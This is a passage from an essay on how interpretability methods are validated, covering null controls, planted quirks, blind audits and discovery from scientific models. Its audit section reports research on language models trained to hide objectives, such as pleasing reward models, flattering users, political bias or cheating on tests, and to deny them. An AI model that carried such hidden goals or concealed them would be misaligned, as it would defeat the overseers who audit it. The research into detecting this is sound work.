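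The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been accurate. Many of these features respond to only one or a few tokens, and a description such as "the word 'bank'" is easy to write and verify. The score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, so it can be high even if the feature reflects nothing the network learned.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks do differ in how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread stays low in random networks but increases in the later layers of trained ones, as one would expect if the features there represent more abstract things. But the noise control also has a high spread, so this measure is useful only alongside other evidence.

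The result also varies with model size. Scores for the smallest random models were noticeably lower than for the trained ones, and in an earlier study of one-layer models, the scores distinguished random models from trained ones. So a method that passes a null test on one network may fail it on another.

### When passing a null test isn't enough

A method that rejects empty cases can still be wrong about the cases it accepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this for SAE features in two small Pythia models, at two layers each.

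The researchers named each feature after the next token most strongly associated with it. A feature passed the test if that token was more than four times as common when the feature was active as in general. They tried the test on four kinds of fake feature, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features, at each of the four layers, and it rejected all 16.

They then took the 150 features with the strongest association at each layer and tested whether the features did what their names suggested. They removed each feature's contribution and measured whether the model got worse at predicting the associated token than at predicting other tokens. They used separate texts for naming the features and for testing them. They also compared each feature with others that were about equally active but had a different association.

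Of 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable comparison. The removal test supported 45% of these, but only 0.5% of the comparison features. The original association was therefore informative, because features that passed the naming test were far more likely to have the expected effect. But more than half of them didn't show that effect, even though the naming test had rejected every fake.

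Rejecting all 16 fakes was less impressive than it sounds. Even the most realistic ones, noisy copies of real features, had lost much of the association, so they were easy to reject. And if the 16 had been a random sample from a larger population, that result would be consistent with a method that accepts up to about 17% of that population.

The removal test could also have missed real effects. To check, the researchers built directions that should affect a chosen token and ran the test on them. At the smaller model's two layers, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the real features. If it detects real features' effects equally well, about 44% of those features have the effect, so missed detections explain little of the shortfall. At the larger model's two layers, removing the built directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

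The features that failed may still be relevant. When the researchers turned features on where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A feature's name may describe the effect of adding the feature but not of removing it, perhaps because other parts of the network compensate.

In the invented example, finding no mechanism in a null network was strong evidence because the unreliable method reported its mechanism in nearly every network. A method that finds nothing in random networks but often misdescribes trained ones would easily pass the same test. To detect that flaw, researchers need networks that contain a mechanism and a way to know what it is.

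### Planted mechanisms

A planted mechanism is one that researchers put into a network so that they know the right answer. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave Mistral and Qwen models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method then ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on texts that brought out the objective than on harmless ones. In all six runs, a feature for the planted objective ranked first, with top examples that mentioned the mousse by name.

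This shows that the method can find the right feature when researchers already have texts that reveal the objective, but not that someone who had never heard of Lunaria Mousse would have known which texts to compare.

Planting also involves a trade-off. If researchers train a network realistically, they can't be sure it learned the mechanism they intended. If they force it to learn a particular mechanism, they know what is there, but it may not resemble anything ordinary training would produce. A method could then do well on planted mechanisms by detecting traces of the planting.

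Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

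A common way to plant a quirk is to train a finished model further on examples of it. To make the quirk more realistic, Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added to the data in one stage of the model's original training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They also tried distillation, in which a second model learns the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already has it.

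They then applied several interpretability methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in the distilled models, and 10.8% in the models that acquired the quirk during a stage of their original training.

These models behaved alike, so the strength of the quirk can't explain most of the difference. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training examples may be written in an unnatural style, which leaves traces that a distilled model doesn't inherit. Retraining one set of models with the data in a different order produced little variation, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gaps either.

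The results don't show which planted quirks are most like natural ones. Being hard to find isn't a reliable sign that a quirk is realistic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should make the process more like ordinary training, sometimes lowered the oracles' accuracy and sometimes raised it. A high score on one kind of planted quirk shows only that the method can find quirks planted that way, in that sort of model. All the models were small, with around a billion parameters, and the best results generally required access to the model from before the quirk was planted. A naturally trained model may have no such earlier version to compare.

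### Blind audits

Someone who knows what is in a network can easily read it into ambiguous features. A blind audit prevents this by hiding the answer from the people or programs that look for it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model that its creators had trained to hide an objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective.

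The model's hidden objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The teams could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) along with other techniques. Anthropic later rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. Simple methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs failed to uncover the objective, although an SAE feature related to reinforcement learning was active in some of the model's answers.

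The blind audit removes part of the circular reasoning. The trainers fixed the right answer beforehand, so the teams couldn't earn credit for an explanation merely because it looked plausible. Still, the three successes out of four all involve one model with one objective, and they reflect the teams' skill and other techniques as well as the SAEs. A team also can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

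Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with a model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

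With ten guesses, an agent that never looked at the model might sometimes succeed by listing common faults such as flattery. But the tested agent had ten guesses with every tool, so comparisons between tools are more informative than the success rates themselves.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to answer as if it were the user | 53.2% |
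| Many answers started for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't look inside the model. The agent did worse with the honesty tool than with no tool, because models often produced false confessions and the agent wasted time investigating them. The tool was a bit like the unreliable method in the invented example, which reports a mechanism whether or not it is there.

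Tools that use a model's internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

An audit can fail even when the tool provides useful evidence. In an audit of a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Since a blind audit tests the tool and the auditor together, researchers need to examine what the tool revealed before concluding that it failed.

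Blind audits keep investigators from knowing the answer in advance, but they don't make the planted behaviours realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they planted are narrow and may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in training. They also didn't remove faults that the original model already had, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar audits to compare interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

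### When methods can correct one another

A defender of this circular reasoning could say that every science starts this way. The first method can't be certified by methods that are already certified, because there are none. Researchers begin with several imperfect methods, compare their results and investigate disagreements, which helps them correct each method over time. People who first looked through a telescope could point it at a distant building, then walk over to check what they had seen. This check was useful even though their eyes were imperfect, because eyes and lenses go wrong in different ways.

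This is a good defence, but it depends on the methods being able to disagree, and the invented example can show how much. Suppose a second method has already reported nothing on a null network, so the researcher gives it a 0.82 probability of being reliable. The first method starts at 0.5, and the two methods make errors independently. The researcher applies both to a trained network in which the mechanism has a probability of 0.8, as before.

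| First method | Second method | Probability that the first is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| reports the mechanism | reports it | 0.52 |
| reports the mechanism | reports nothing | 0.34 |
| reports nothing | reports it | 0.43 |
| reports nothing | reports nothing | 0.75 |

To see where the second row comes from, start with the chance that the second method stays silent. This is about 0.12 if the mechanism is present and 0.77 if it is absent. If the first method is reliable, the chance of the observed disagreement is

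$$0.8\times0.9\times0.12+0.2\times0.1\times0.77\approx0.10.$$

If the first method is unreliable, the chance is

$$0.8\times(0.8\times0.12+0.2\times0.77)\approx0.20.$$

The first method is therefore about half as likely to be reliable as not, which gives a probability of about 0.34.

When both methods report the expected mechanism, their agreement provides almost no evidence that the first is reliable, because an unreliable method would probably have reported it too. Researchers learn much more when the methods disagree, or when neither reports a mechanism that everyone expected. If most published comparisons are agreements, researchers will therefore learn less about the methods than the number of comparisons suggests.

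The table also assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods rely on patching, and patching activates a normally inactive pathway, both will report that pathway. Their agreement is then little better evidence than running one method twice. This limits what we can learn about Khadka's program from published circuits. Comparing the program's circuits with evidence from the weights, or with predictions about the model's behaviour on unusual prompts, would be a more independent check.

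The study of null controls comes closer to the ideal. It named features by what occurred when they were active, then tested the names by changing the features and watching the output. Those two measurements can easily disagree, and for many features they did. The researchers then checked the second test against directions with a known purpose and found it unreliable at two of the four layers.

One case can support both a finding and the method behind it, provided that something else establishes the finding. In AuditBench, one model was sceptical of attempts to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. With an SAE it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the model's answers showed its bias. Those answers confirmed the behaviour whether or not the SAE was reliable. The case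 can therefore also count as evidence for the SAE, since a poor method would have been unlikely to point to AI regulation out of all possible topics.

However, this was one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used while developing their tools. They adjusted the tools according to how much the output revealed about those models' hidden behaviours. The case still confirms that the agent was right about the model, but because it was also used to develop the SAE tool, a fairer test of the tool would use only the other 44 models.

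## When an explanation of a model counts as a discovery

A discovery can be a mechanism inside a model or a fact about the world that the model was trained on. An agent that uncovers a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation has discovered something about the model, but nothing about whether regulation works. Scientists often also want facts about the world, so they train networks on tissue samples or molecules and explain the networks in the hope of learning about diseases or drugs.

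### Five claims about one component

For mechanisms inside a model, Hu and colleagues propose principles drawn from neuroscience, where researchers have spent decades working out what a recording or a lesion can show. The principles separate claims that are easy to run together. Applied to one of GPT-2's name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" into the prediction, the claims would be:

1. Information about the right name is present in the head's output.
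2. The model uses this information to choose the next word.
3. The head's role is to copy the name it attends to.
4. Other heads direct it to "Mary" by steering it away from the repeated name.
5. This organisation stays the same for other sentences, or in other models.

A probe that reads the right name from the head's output would show that the output contains the name. Showing that the model uses the name takes more evidence, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. The same is true of brains. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and see what happens to the model's output. Even then, a small effect can mislead, because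 other parts of the model may compensate, as backup heads did when researchers removed GPT-2's name movers.

A large effect can also mislead researchers about whether a behaviour depends on a component. Zebra finches sing worse as soon as researchers temporarily silence one region of their brain, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Part of the immediate effect occurs because the sudden silencing also disturbs other regions further along the pathway.

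An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. For the third claim, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation the component is thought to perform, then predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone. Wang and colleagues ran this sort of test when they checked that name mover heads copy names in general. The result counts against the idea that these heads merely favour "Mary", but the test used only names. Trying words such as "store" would show whether the heads copy only names or any word they attend to.

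The fourth claim concerns how the roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which mice had to wait before moving. During the wait, neural activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might have sustained its own activity, both might have held the same information as a safeguard, or each might have depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown this. In GPT-2, researchers used path patching to test the connections between heads, and they found the backup heads by knocking out several heads together.

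Testing the fifth claim requires new conditions, such as different sentences, models or training runs. Whether the claim holds may depend on the level of description. When follow-ups to the GPT-2 study used sentences that repeated both names, the heads carried over better than the connections did. Hu and colleagues cite similar results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where individual features vary between training runs but the broader subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A failure at this step may mean that the researcher chose the wrong thing to study. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a neuron, head or feature as a hypothesis too. They don't expect every study to take the steps in order, and at each step they ask how much the result depends on how it was measured.

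A researcher could test the first four claims on the same Mary-and-John prompts by taking new measurements at each step. The new measurements are needed because a researcher can't predict an ablation's effect from a probe's success, or tell from an ablation which other heads are involved. Only the fifth claim requires new cases. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough at any step, so researchers could agree on the sequence of steps and still disagree about whether there is enough evidence for the claims about the name movers.

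### Predicting failures that nobody has seen

An explanation would be more useful if it revealed where a model will fail before anyone has seen it fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability should aim for this. Ordinary tests cover only the problems somebody thought to include. If researchers understood a model's internal workings, they could write tests for weaknesses nobody had suspected.

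The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a translation model learns from texts where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. To translate "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, the model has to choose a gender, and it writes "El doctor". A neuron involved in this choice might respond to doctors or to men, and the training texts can't show which. But if researchers found that the model's representations of profession and gender were entangled, they could predict mistakes about female doctors and write sentences to test for them, even if nobody had ever noticed gender bias in translation.

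Examining the training data isn't a substitute for looking inside the model. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Some popular datasets contained clues that revealed many answers to anyone who read only one of the sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily rely on these clues.

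Findings about a model's internals can also fail to carry over. Researchers used chat-formatted text to find an SAE feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't generalise to ordinary web text. Any prediction about web text based on it would have been unreliable. The paper rates four families of methods for prediction. SAEs and probes get a "maybe". Attention patterns get a "no", and so do concept bottleneck models, which make decisions through concepts that experts have labelled.

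The GPT-2 study nevertheless had a small success. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit detects the repeated name, and from this they correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors.

A more demanding test would measure how many more failures researchers find by looking inside a model than by experimenting with its inputs. In the audit of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent did much better with an SAE than with chat alone. But researchers had planted that bias, so the result is weak evidence about faults that arise in ordinary training.

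A correct prediction of this sort both supports the explanation and reveals a new fact about the model. So for mechanisms inside a model, explanation and discovery both need evidence from experiments on the model. An established discovery needs more of this evidence, enough to rule out other accounts of what the component does.

### From a model to the world

Experiments on a model may reveal much less about the world than about the model. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, discuss AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned to do this from about 170,000 known structures. Its predictions are excellent, but they don't show how a protein folds. There is evidence that the network has learned some of the relevant physics, so a good explanation of the network might help explain folding.

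Would a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate network be enough? Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it would not. Their argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world.
2. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model.
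3. Different mechanisms can produce the same outcomes, so a reliable model may work differently from the thing it predicts.
4. Neither reliability nor faithfulness compares the model's mechanism with the one in the world, so both can be perfect whether or not the mechanisms match.

*Conclusion:* Reliability and faithfulness together don't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

The third premise is easiest to see when a model relies on a proxy, something that accompanies the real cause without being part of it. Oh and Jin describe a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between positive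 and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the networks did rely on the markers, as the maps had indicated.

The markers have nothing to do with the disease. They predicted it because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, where the markers no longer predicted the disease, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful to the networks, but it would have misled a scientist who read it as an account of COVID-19.

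Testing at new hospitals exposed these proxies, but it might not expose all of them. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease will make the same predictions at every hospital, and adding more hospitals won't separate them. A sick patient lying like a healthy one would, but by assumption no such patient ever turns up. Researchers would have to alter an image to add the disease without changing the position, or find a ward where all patients lie the same way. To do either, they need to know something about the disease or the ward that isn't in the model. (Rival circuits that agree on every available prompt pose the same problem inside a network.)

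Medicine long struggled with a proxy of this kind. In a *Position* paper on scientific discovery, the statistician Tyler McCormick gives the example of miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved people's health. But removing waste removes both the smell and the microbes, so even a successful cleanup fitted both miasma theory and germ theory. More records of smells and deaths would not have settled which theory was right. Germ theory became convincing only when new evidence separated exposure to particular microbes from exposure to bad smells.

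McCormick's general standard is that evidence settles a question about a mechanism only if the answer is the same for every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. He worries that language models make this standard easier to ignore, because they can quickly turn many possible mechanisms into one fluent story.

One reply to Oh and Jin is that scientists can build knowledge about the world into a network. If the network's structure has to follow the known causes of a disease, a faithful explanation of the network will describe those causes. Oh and Jin agree, but they point out that this part of the explanation isn't a discovery, because the scientists supplied it themselves. The network could still differ from the world in the details that the scientists left open.

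Their argument is convincing as long as one doesn't read too much into it. It shows that reliability and faithfulness aren't enough to justify a claim about the world, but an explanation of a model can still be *some* evidence for one. Take an invented example in which a scientist gives a feature of a tissue sample a 20% chance of being involved in a disease. The scientist thinks a reliable model would use the feature with probability 0.8 if it is involved and 0.3 if it isn't. A faithful explanation then shows that the model uses it. The probability that the feature is involved rises to

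$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.3}=0.4.$$

The explanation has doubled the probability, but the feature is still probably irrelevant. If the scientist knew that the data were full of proxies and set the second figure at 0.8 too, the probability would stay at 20%. These figures depend on how the data were collected and what else might predict the disease. Oh and Jin's point is that no measure of reliability or faithfulness provides them.

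### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of a model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but they say even this requires some connection to the world outside the model, such as an existing theory or a possible experiment. Without that connection, a promising hypothesis can't be distinguished from a description of the markers on an X-ray.

Oh (2024) defended this use of explanations in an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. The paper replies to critics of post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training a model that people can't understand directly. They object that such explanations only approximate the model, and that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring its behaviour. Oh concedes much of this but notes that scientists have always learned from simplified models. An approximate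 explanation can still be valuable if researchers are clear about its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests.

Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on stained sections of human pancreas and used attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. The explanations led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The researchers suggested that the fat cells might affect how the islets work.

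This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Oh calls it validated too soon. The measurement confirms that the distance differs between the groups but doesn't show that fat cells affect islets. Oh also doesn't describe a test on tissue from other people. If the researchers measured the same sections they had used to train the networks, the test was partly circular, since the networks had learned to pick out whatever distinguished the two groups in that sample.

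Boge and Mosig are stricter about testing. They want a hypothesis $H$ drawn from a model to predict some new evidence $E$ that its rival $H'$ rules out, so that roughly

$$P(E\mid H)\approx1\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(E\mid H')\approx0.$$

Boge and Mosig's historical example is the botanist Robert Brown, who saw tiny grains from pollen moving in water. A vital force in living matter could have explained the movement, until Brown saw lifeless particles move the same way. The condition is close to Mayo's idea of a severe test, though they state it in Bayesian terms.

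They apply it to three medical examples, and in two of them the explanation doesn't lead to a tested discovery about the world. In the first, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tumours. The network might have been responding to cancerous tissue or just to bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to locate the cancer independently, and the results matched the regions the network had highlighted. This properly tested a claim about the network. It also shows that a claim about a model sometimes needs evidence from outside the model, because "this network detects cancerous tissue" is partly a claim about the tissue.

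In the second case, a network identified a genetic type of bowel tumour, and its heatmaps highlighted areas containing mucus. Doctors already knew that this type of tumour is linked to mucus and used that knowledge to interpret the heatmaps, so the match was not a fresh test of the mechanism. In predictivist terms, the explanation made no use-novel prediction.

The third example comes closest to a discovery about the world. Drug researchers want to know why some molecules act on two biological targets while similar ones act on only one. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to tell the two groups apart. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. For several molecules that act on two targets, the features that contributed most to the prediction formed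 the structure of caffeine.

This suggested that containing caffeine helps a larger molecule act on both targets. But the pattern might have been peculiar to the molecules in the sample. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different group of molecules containing caffeine also acted on two targets, an enzyme called monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. The result agreed with the hypothesis, and nobody had used it to construct the hypothesis, so it was use-novel evidence despite being old, as Mercury's orbit was for Einstein.

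Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left, which seems too strong. The 2008 study was about caffeine derivatives, so it can't show what similar molecules would do without the caffeine. A literature search may also find a supporting study more easily than an unpublished failure. Caffeine clearly isn't sufficient, because a few molecules in the sample contained it but were known to act on only one target. The forests misclassified nearly all of them. The hypothesis probably doesn't extend to all pairs of targets either. In an earlier study, models trained on one pair usually did no better than guessing on another.

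The independent evidence also makes the finding less novel. Chemists had already shown in 2008 that some molecules containing caffeine act on both targets, so the model's contribution was to suggest a more general pattern. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) suspect that this tension between prior evidence and novelty is hard to avoid. They take interpreting a scientific model to mean understanding the mechanism it describes, and they question whether people can do that without prior knowledge. If they can't, the findings that are easiest to interpret will tend to be the least surprising. The caffeine example suggests that a finding can be interpretable and still partly new if the model points to a new combination of things that scientists already understand.

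Explanation and discovery need different kinds of evidence when the discovery is about the world. Shapley values can explain why a random forest classified a molecule as it did, and rerunning the forest on an altered description of the molecule can confirm that explanation. Neither method can show what caffeine does in a real molecule. To find that out, Boge and Mosig suggest comparing large and varied groups of molecules with and without caffeine, or altering the caffeine part of a molecule, if the chemistry allows it, and checking whether the molecule still acts on both targets. Chemists could run either experiment without the model that led to it.
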